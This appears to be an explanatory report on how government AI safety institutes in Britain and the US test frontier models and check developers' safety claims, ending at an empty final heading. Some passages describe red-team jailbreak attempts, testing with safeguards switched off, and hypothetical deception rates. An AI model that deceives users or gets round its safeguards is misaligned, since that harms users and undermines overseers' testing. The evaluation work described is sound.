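# Government AI safety institutes as independent replicators of developers' safety claims

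## What are the institutes, and what would it mean to replicate a safety claim?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks those models pose. Two of them, one British and one American, test leading developers' models before public release. The developers also run their own safety tests and publish the results. Hardly anyone outside the companies can repeat those tests, because the companies keep the models and much of the test material to themselves. A government institute with early access to a model is therefore one of the few bodies that can check what a developer has reported.

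### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute dates from 2023, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It was founded because governments had little knowledge of their own about the technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025; "UK AISI" below covers both periods. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early post by the institute's staff, gives its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable of their day. The core of that mission stayed largely the same after the name change. The GOV.UK page *AI Security Institute* now describes it as a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, together with work on ways to reduce them.

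UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and GOV.UK lists it there. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office and that other departments would take over the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In September the Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at the institute in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's own website still describes it as part of DSIT because the footer is out of date. The same footer appears beneath a letter that the institute's directors posted on 30 November 2026.

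### The US centre

The American institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It opened that November as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems.

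On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Reporters differed on how much else had changed. Investing News Network described a sharp ideological break, whereas FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as much the same.

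The list of tasks gives some support to both. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also acquired the job of assessing adversaries' AI systems and of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre:

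- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Checking what American developers report about their own models is not among them, although the evaluations that CAISI still runs could serve that end.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). That autumn CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". "CAISI" below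 means the American body under any of its three names. It remains a unit of the Commerce Department, though its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### What the institutes cannot do

Neither institute can license a model or block its release. The American position is based on the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under section 3(c), which the law firm Arnold & Porter quoted in *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), nothing in that provision authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or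 permits for new models.

UK AISI also depends on cooperation. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about AI risk on 30 November 2026, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This wording suggests that the institute cannot compel companies to cooperate.

Governments have other ways to stop a model. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary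 in name only. The Center is an advocacy think tank and a critic of the administration, but the two episodes show that a developer may have strong reasons to agree to a request. The legal instrument was export control, however, so they do not show that CAISI itself has the power to stop a model. Outsiders also cannot tell how much CAISI's test results count in such decisions, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

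A bill before Congress would make testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so even under this bill the NSA, rather than CAISI, would have the power to hold back a model.

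### System cards and the claims in them

Most of what developers tell the public about safety appears in system cards, which are reports describing a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the safety tests behind the decision to release it. Readers can usually learn what the developer tested and how the model scored, but they can seldom run the same tests.

The first obstacle to replication is getting access to the same model the developer tested. Most leading models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights (the numbers produced by training) private. Outsiders use a closed model through a public service with the developer's filters switched on, but the developer may have tested it without those filters. The developer may also have tested a different checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at some point in training. Open-weight models do not have this problem because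 anyone can download their weights.

The test itself is also hard to reproduce. Developers hold back many questions so that future models cannot train on the answers, and questions about weapons are dangerous to publish. Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute lists methods such as better prompts, different sampling settings, extra training on similar tasks, ways around the safeguards, and a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. A tester who does not know these choices cannot reproduce the score, even with the same model and questions.

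System cards contain four rather different kinds of claim, and they are not equally easy to check. The first three examples below are invented.

**What a model can do.** A developer might report that its model solved 30 of 100 hacking exercises. The 30 successes show that the model can do those exercises, but it might have solved some of the other 70 with a better scaffold or more attempts. UK AISI's staff conceded that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to get as much from a system as a determined user could. The claims that matter most for safety tend to be that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, and these are the hardest to establish.

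A developer may claim that its model's safeguards hold because expert attackers found no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. An institute can refute this claim by finding one such jailbreak, but if its attacks fail, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. The result also depends on which safeguards the attackers faced, since the model may be trained to refuse harmful requests and the developer may have placed separate filters and monitors around it.

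Some safety claims describe how a model tends to behave. A developer might report in a model card that less than one per cent of the model's answers are deceptive. That rate applies only to the conversations used in the test, and the same model could have a very different rate on another set. Disagreement about such a claim is therefore mostly about whether the test conversations resemble how people will actually use the model.

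Some of a developer's claims are about what it did internally. System cards, for example, make claims about which version the company tested or who reviewed the results. OpenAI made a claim of the same type in its GPT-5.6 launch announcement, writing of its dealings with the US government that "we previewed our plans and the models' capabilities ahead of today's launch". No experiment on the model can confirm these claims about past events, so anyone who wants to check them has to look at records or ask the people involved.

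### Rerun, retest and evidence review

To "replicate" a claim could mean three things. A *rerun* repeats the developer's test on the same model, with settings as close to the original as possible. A *retest* uses a different test of the same claim on the same model. An *evidence review* assesses the developer's own data, logs and reasoning, without new test runs.

The invented hacking claim shows how they differ. Suppose the exercises are "capture the flag" tasks, a format UK AISI uses extensively, in which the model must find text hidden in a target computer system. The developer reports 30 successes out of 100 and concludes that the model would be of limited use to a serious attacker.

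For a rerun, the institute needs the same 100 tasks, the same checkpoint, the same scaffold and the same limits on time and computing. If it gets a score of 45, either there is a problem with the published figure or the two set-ups differ. The developer may have made a scoring error, or it may have run the whole suite five times, obtained scores between 30 and 50, and published the lowest. Reruns usually expose such problems, but they don't fix a bad test. If 40 of the target systems have a fault that makes the flag unreachable, the model will fail those 40 tasks in both the developer's run and the institute's. The institute will then get a similar score and appear to confirm a conclusion that neither of them has grounds for.

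In a retest, the institute uses its own tasks and perhaps its own scaffold. If the model now solves 60 out of 100, the developer's reassuring conclusion is in doubt, and people might discover the faulty tasks while looking for the reason. But the new score does not identify the reason. The institute's tasks may have been easier, its scaffold better or its computing budget larger, or the developer may have sent a later checkpoint. Both scores could also be accurate, each for its own test. A retest that agrees with the developer is stronger evidence than a rerun that agrees, because two different tests are less likely to share a flaw.

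In an evidence review, the institute reads the records of the original runs. Reviewers could find in the logs the 40 broken targets, the four runs that the developer left out, or a model that kept stopping because it had hit its output limit. This is often the quickest way to explain why two scores differ. But the developer supplies the evidence, so reviewers may not receive every log, and the logs cannot show what the model would have done under untested conditions.

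The value of each method depends on the kind of claim. Rerunning a developer's old attacks on a safeguard mainly shows that those attacks still fail, so a retest with new attackers adds much more. For a claim about a model's behaviour, a rerun can confirm how often the behaviour occurs in the test conversations, but not whether those conversations were well chosen. Institutes can check claims about what the company did internally only through an evidence review.

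### What UK AISI says its evaluations are for

UK AISI counts checking developers' claims among its purposes. *Early lessons* lists as the first benefit of independent evaluation that it provides "an independent source of verification of claims made by companies about capabilities and safety". It argues that outside testers have no stake in the result and can decide for themselves which risks to examine. The other benefits it lists are helping developers improve their systems, advancing the science of evaluation, and keeping governments informed. It adds that a state body can draw on national security expertise.

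Most of the methods in the same post are for a retest. UK AISI writes its own question sets, and a language model grades the answers using a marking guide from human experts. It also gives agents multi-step tasks, asks specialists to probe models by hand, and runs studies comparing people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. None of this requires the developer's test, and the post does not describe repeating one.

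At the time of the post, the institute was piloting three tiers of testing. It began with automated tests that took a few days. If the results were concerning or surprising, it moved on to one or two weeks of manual work and then to several weeks of expert studies. A conflict with the developer's published figures might well count as surprising, but the trigger the staff specified was a jump in dangerous capability. This scheme suits a body whose first concern is to find new risks, but a claim that a model is harmless could pass through the lightest tier with little scrutiny. The staff warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

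UK AISI also declined to call its work certification, because it considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. That statement predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, but its leaders have not grown more confident about safety since. In November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter concerns the techniques for making models safe, whereas the earlier statement concerned the tests. If both are right, UK AISI can tell a developer that a particular claim survived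 a particular test, but not that the model is safe.

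## Which models do the institutes get to test, and who can withdraw access?

A pre-deployment test begins with an offer from the developer. Because neither institute can demand a model, the developer largely decides which version the testers receive, when they receive it and which protections to switch off for them. UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is an example.

### One test from start to finish

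UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, only days after the institute finished.

The test took place on Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The institute had spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model controlled a virtual machine connected to the network but had no login for the domain, and it had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account. OpenAI's usual protections against hacking requests were turned off. The institute therefore cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its results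 do not reflect performance in public deployment, where those protections operate.

Four days is a short time for such a test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but the median attempt took 15.4 hours, so the institute must have run several in parallel. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on the same range. At that speed, testers could run only two attempts in sequence in four days, and they would have little chance to use what they learned from one attempt to improve the scaffold for the next.

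The Prime Minister had the findings before he spoke about AI risk on 30 November, and the institute published them the next day, about two weeks after the launch. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. The institute was measuring what the model could do without those safeguards, so neither point contradicts the finding.

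UK AISI also reports problems to the developers. Xander Davies leads its red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. He said companies "try to fix it, report something back to us", as quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

This access goes well beyond what a customer gets. In late July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). These classifiers are filters around the model that ordinary users cannot turn off. Davies's team also attacks chatbots with an algorithm that sends thousands of prompts, which requires an interface that accepts bulk queries and a developer that will not suspend the account for sending them.

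The institute has less access to the companies' internal processes. The Star reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train their leading models. If a system card stated that the company had removed virology papers from the training data, the institute could test whether the model was ignorant of virology, but it would have no training records to confirm that the papers had been removed.

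### What the agreements provide

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that these two partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions without creating legal duties.

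The agreements cover both testing and related research with the companies. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part in the tests, and some tests can take place in classified environments. NIST said developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can examine capabilities relevant to national security.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. This total is hard to interpret because the announcement does not break it down. It seems to cover tests both before and after release, and may include several evaluations of the same model. The announcement also does not mention any attempt to repeat a developer's own test. It lists the agreements' purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and keeping the government informed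 about AI capabilities and international competition.

UK AISI has reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, an American transatlantic policy think tank. Much about these arrangements is secret, including the full list of models tested. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

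Narayan gave more detail in July, when he told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that, among recent models, the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). He did not mention xAI or Meta.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before its launch, and often afterwards. An institute that starts early may therefore test a version that nobody will use. How much this matters depends on the claim being tested.

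If an early checkpoint can break into a network, the released model very probably can too, since developers rarely train a model to become less able. A failure is weaker evidence that the released model lacks the ability, because the developer may have trained it further after the test. A rerun on the wrong checkpoint is also hard to interpret, because the extra training could explain the whole difference between the institute's score and the one in the system card.

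Claims about safeguards are harder to replicate because a developer may adjust its filters up to the day of release, sometimes in response to what the institute has found. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release, according to CEPA. Such fixes benefit the public but complicate replication, because each one produces a new configuration that the institute has not attacked. Only another round of attacks can show whether the fix works and whether it has opened a new gap. An institute therefore needs more time with the model when it finds flaws.

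Charlie Maynard, a member of the Business and Trade Committee, raised this problem at the July hearing. He said that UK AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its testing of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results from a compressed window. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee further details. The two accounts may be compatible, because an institute can run a full set of evaluations on a model without having the chance to check the developer's final safeguards.

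Claims about a model's behaviour are also sensitive to late changes. A little more training, or new standing instructions from the developer, could change how often a model deceives users without much affecting its score in a hacking test. An institute that wants to confirm how often a model deceives users needs the released version and the instructions the developer gives it in use.

Testing after release solves part of the problem, because the institute can examine the model people are using. For claims about safeguards, this can be better than an early test. But the developer may keep updating the service, so the version behind the published figures may no longer be available. Without the developer's cooperation, the institute also has only the access any customer has. The filters will block many of its questions about weapons or hacking, and it cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability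 or the filter is hiding it. Developers can still cooperate after release, as Anthropic did in late July, when the institute tested Mythos 5 with the cyber classifiers off several weeks after the model's launch.

A late test also cannot influence the decision to release. The delay doesn't change whether the developer's claim is true, but people may have relied on the claim before the test. The harm is greatest with open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall them if the test finds problems.

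### The access dispute of 2026

UK AISI's position looked secure in April 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but not released it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published findings on the model's hacking ability six days after the announcement.

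The first disruption came in June. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By then the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls. Its letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use the two models, according to S&P Global (2026). Taken literally, this would have covered the institute's British staff. The controls were temporary, and the institute was testing Mythos 5 again by 25 July, so any interruption was brief.

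The episode showed that the US government could cut off foreign testers at very short notice and on disputed legal grounds. Congressman Sam Liccardo asked the Commerce Department which laws and technical evaluations it had based its decision on (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *6.18.26 letter to commerce department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

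On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had no part in the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had written to the chair of the Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1.

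On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan's summary in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

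If that was the policy all along, it did not always exclude UK AISI, which had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. American reviewers may have finished with that model first. It is also unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, and Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned coordinating with the US government to widen access. But Anthropic declined to comment and, according to Bloomberg, gave UK AISI no explanation. It may have followed a government request, anticipated one or made its own decision.

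The dispute eased in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed course, and in a London speech the next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", as quoted by The Indian Express. Argon is a Google model, and the White House request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the speech did not prove that those two companies had resumed their deliveries. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI had resumed, but it does not show whether Anthropic has.

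*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted about 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond that model.

Personal diplomacy seems to have restored access. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". CEPA reported that Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, has called its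 partnership with the US government "very robust" because of the two countries' intelligence ties. The September request came despite those ties, which may have helped to end it.

Even a rule giving the US government first access would weaken UK AISI's ability to check developers' claims. If the US government used the full 30 days that its voluntary framework allows and the developer launched soon afterwards, the British testers would get only the last few days before launch, when the developer has the least time to fix any problems they find. They would, however, be more likely to receive the final version of the model.

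### Compulsory access

A legal right to test models would make an institute less dependent on developers' goodwill. The European Commission has had such a right since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows it to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the law, or when it is investigating serious risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

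The Act does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so the Commission can insist on seeing the model that people use but may not see it until after release. UK AISI often sees a model earlier, but may never test the final version. Because the Commission is enforcing a law, its evaluations may repeat a developer's tests where compliance depends on them, but it has no general task of checking system cards.

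Britain has no equivalent power, and at the July hearing Maynard asked Narayan whether this was satisfactory. Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the US had obtained pre-deployment access through a statute. He said Britain was the only country other than the US that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, although none of the three trained its models there. He attributed this to the skill the government had built at the institute. He did not rule out legislation, but argued that ministers should judge any new mechanism by whether it would secure the same access.

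The dispute in September weakened this argument, because Britain briefly lost part of the access that Narayan had offered as proof that the system worked. He had himself called that access "very tenuous". But a British law might not have helped. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it could have obeyed such a law by staying out of the British market. A developer caught between a British legal duty and a White House request might well keep other models off the British market too.

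Voluntary access has further advantages. A developer that trusts the testers can give them things a statute might not mention, such as a version without safeguards or a filter still in development. It can also share models it never intends to sell. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models are in this group, and a law that applies only to products on the market would not cover them. Companies may be more open about weaknesses when the testers cannot punish them. A voluntary arrangement can also change as quickly as the technology does, whereas legislators would have to define in advance what the developer must hand over. In eWeek's example, a law would have to specify whether the test covers the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection, which can do far more damage.

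These benefits depend on the developer staying willing to cooperate, and a company has most reason to withhold a model when it expects embarrassing results. A law could set a minimum, such as a fixed number of days with the final version and a duty to explain any refusal, and leave deeper cooperation to agreements. This would give UK AISI a more reliable basis for rerunning the tests in system cards, but it would not bind the US government, which has shown that it can keep a model from foreign testers through export controls or by asking the company.

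## What happens when an institute reruns a developer's benchmark?

Institutes can test open-weight models without most of the usual bargaining over access. CAISI has tested several Chinese ones, and its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is the fullest public example of an institute repeating a developer's own test. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026), published on 1 May after testing in April, concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months.

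CAISI reproduced the DeepSeek score it had chosen as a check. The two estimates differ mainly because they come from different tests, not because the replication failed.

### Reproducing DeepSeek's score

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's model weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no questions to DeepSeek's commercial service, so the company could not see the tests or adjust the model in response.

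Whoever runs a downloaded model has to choose its settings, such as how long it may reason and how random its word choices are. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with open-source software, lists some of them. For example, in its strongest reasoning mode the model needs room for more than 390,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or its answers may be cut off.

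The wrong settings can make a good model score poorly. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro scores 90.1 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in its strongest reasoning mode but only 72.9 per cent with reasoning switched off. GPQA-Diamond is a public set of multiple-choice science questions that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. CAISI reran the benchmark to check its own set-up for errors and got 90 per cent.

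The match makes it unlikely that CAISI had damaged the model or left its reasoning turned off. The check is fairly coarse, though, because V4 Pro scores 89.1 per cent in its second-strongest mode, which is too close to 90.1 for the test to distinguish the two modes. GPQA-Diamond also requires no tools, so it cannot reveal a problem with the scaffold that CAISI used for longer tasks.

The only other benchmark in both reports is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. DeepSeek reported a score of 80.6 per cent for V4 Pro, and CAISI got 74. DeepSeek used its own scaffold and allowed up to 500 steps per task, while CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, with a fixed token budget. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such differences. Its score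 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was only about two points below the one in DeepSeek's report, so the change of set-up may have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus's.

### The tests that DeepSeek had not chosen

CAISI's full suite had nine benchmarks in five domains. Seven of them do not appear in DeepSeek's report, so CAISI was using them to retest the claim that V4 Pro was close to the frontier.

Two of the seven are held-out benchmarks, meaning their tasks are not public. Developers can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, either deliberately or because the questions appear in text collected from the internet. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column, compares public benchmarks to take-home tests, which are easy to cheat on. A held-out benchmark also prevents a developer from publishing only the tests its model does well on, because the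 developer doesn't decide whether anyone runs it.

CAISI built one of the two itself. It is called PortBench, and it asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI's results were as follows, in per cent except for the last row:

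| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no result |
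| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| All | Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within five points of it on six of the nine benchmarks. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on the two held-out benchmarks and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The CTF-Archive-Diamond score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran only some of the exercises and estimated the rest.

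The low held-out scores may have a cause other than DeepSeek training on public questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini showed almost the same pattern, scoring 73 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, compared with V4 Pro's 74 and 44. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. To show that a model had seen the public questions, CAISI would need a private test that closely matched the public one in content and difficulty.

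### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. If its ability is higher, its probability of success rises towards 1. CAISI fitted the ability and difficulty values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks.

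The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of d points multiplies them by 10^(d/400).

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. This 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task about 14 times V4 Pro's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. The ratio of their success rates is smaller and depends on the task's difficulty. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 per cent of the time. The 199-point gap between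 V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 corresponds to a roughly threefold difference in odds.

These figures depend on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability in every domain, which doesn't fit V4 Pro very well. The formula gives Opus 4.6 better odds on every task, but V4 Pro beat it on all three mathematics benchmarks. V4 Pro's score of 800 is a compromise between strong mathematics and weaker hacking and abstract reasoning, so it would be a poor guide to how the two models compare in any one of those domains.

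The method may also be less reliable for AI models than for students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the method's standard tools were made for human testing, whereas AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers. The abilities of AI models may also fall into clusters. CAISI's 35 models are a very small sample by the standards of human testing. CAISI chose the simplest version of the method, partly because that version predicted results well.

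### Two months or eight?

CAISI converted the score into a time lag by comparing V4 Pro with earlier American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. But on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, it looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data, not a claim DeepSeek made. DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the best models and describes V4 Pro as slightly worse than the leading closed models at agentic tasks. It also includes some unflattering results, such as V4 Pro's 38.3 per cent on Apex, a mathematics benchmark on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.9 per cent. The disagreement is therefore between DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and CAISI's of eight, and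 part of the difference may arise because DeepSeek's estimate covers only reasoning.

Press coverage concentrated on the eight-month figure. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, for example, attributed the finding to "a US government benchmark". DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score held up when CAISI reran the benchmark, which suggests that DeepSeek had not inflated its scores, although readers of the coverage could easily conclude that CAISI had caught it doing so. CAISI did challenge the overall impression of the model that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks gave.

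Other estimates of the lag vary too. UK AISI put open models four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the later Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. These estimates cover different models and dates, so they don't show which figure was right for V4 Pro. Eight months is towards the upper end of the range.

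### Was CAISI's comparison fair?

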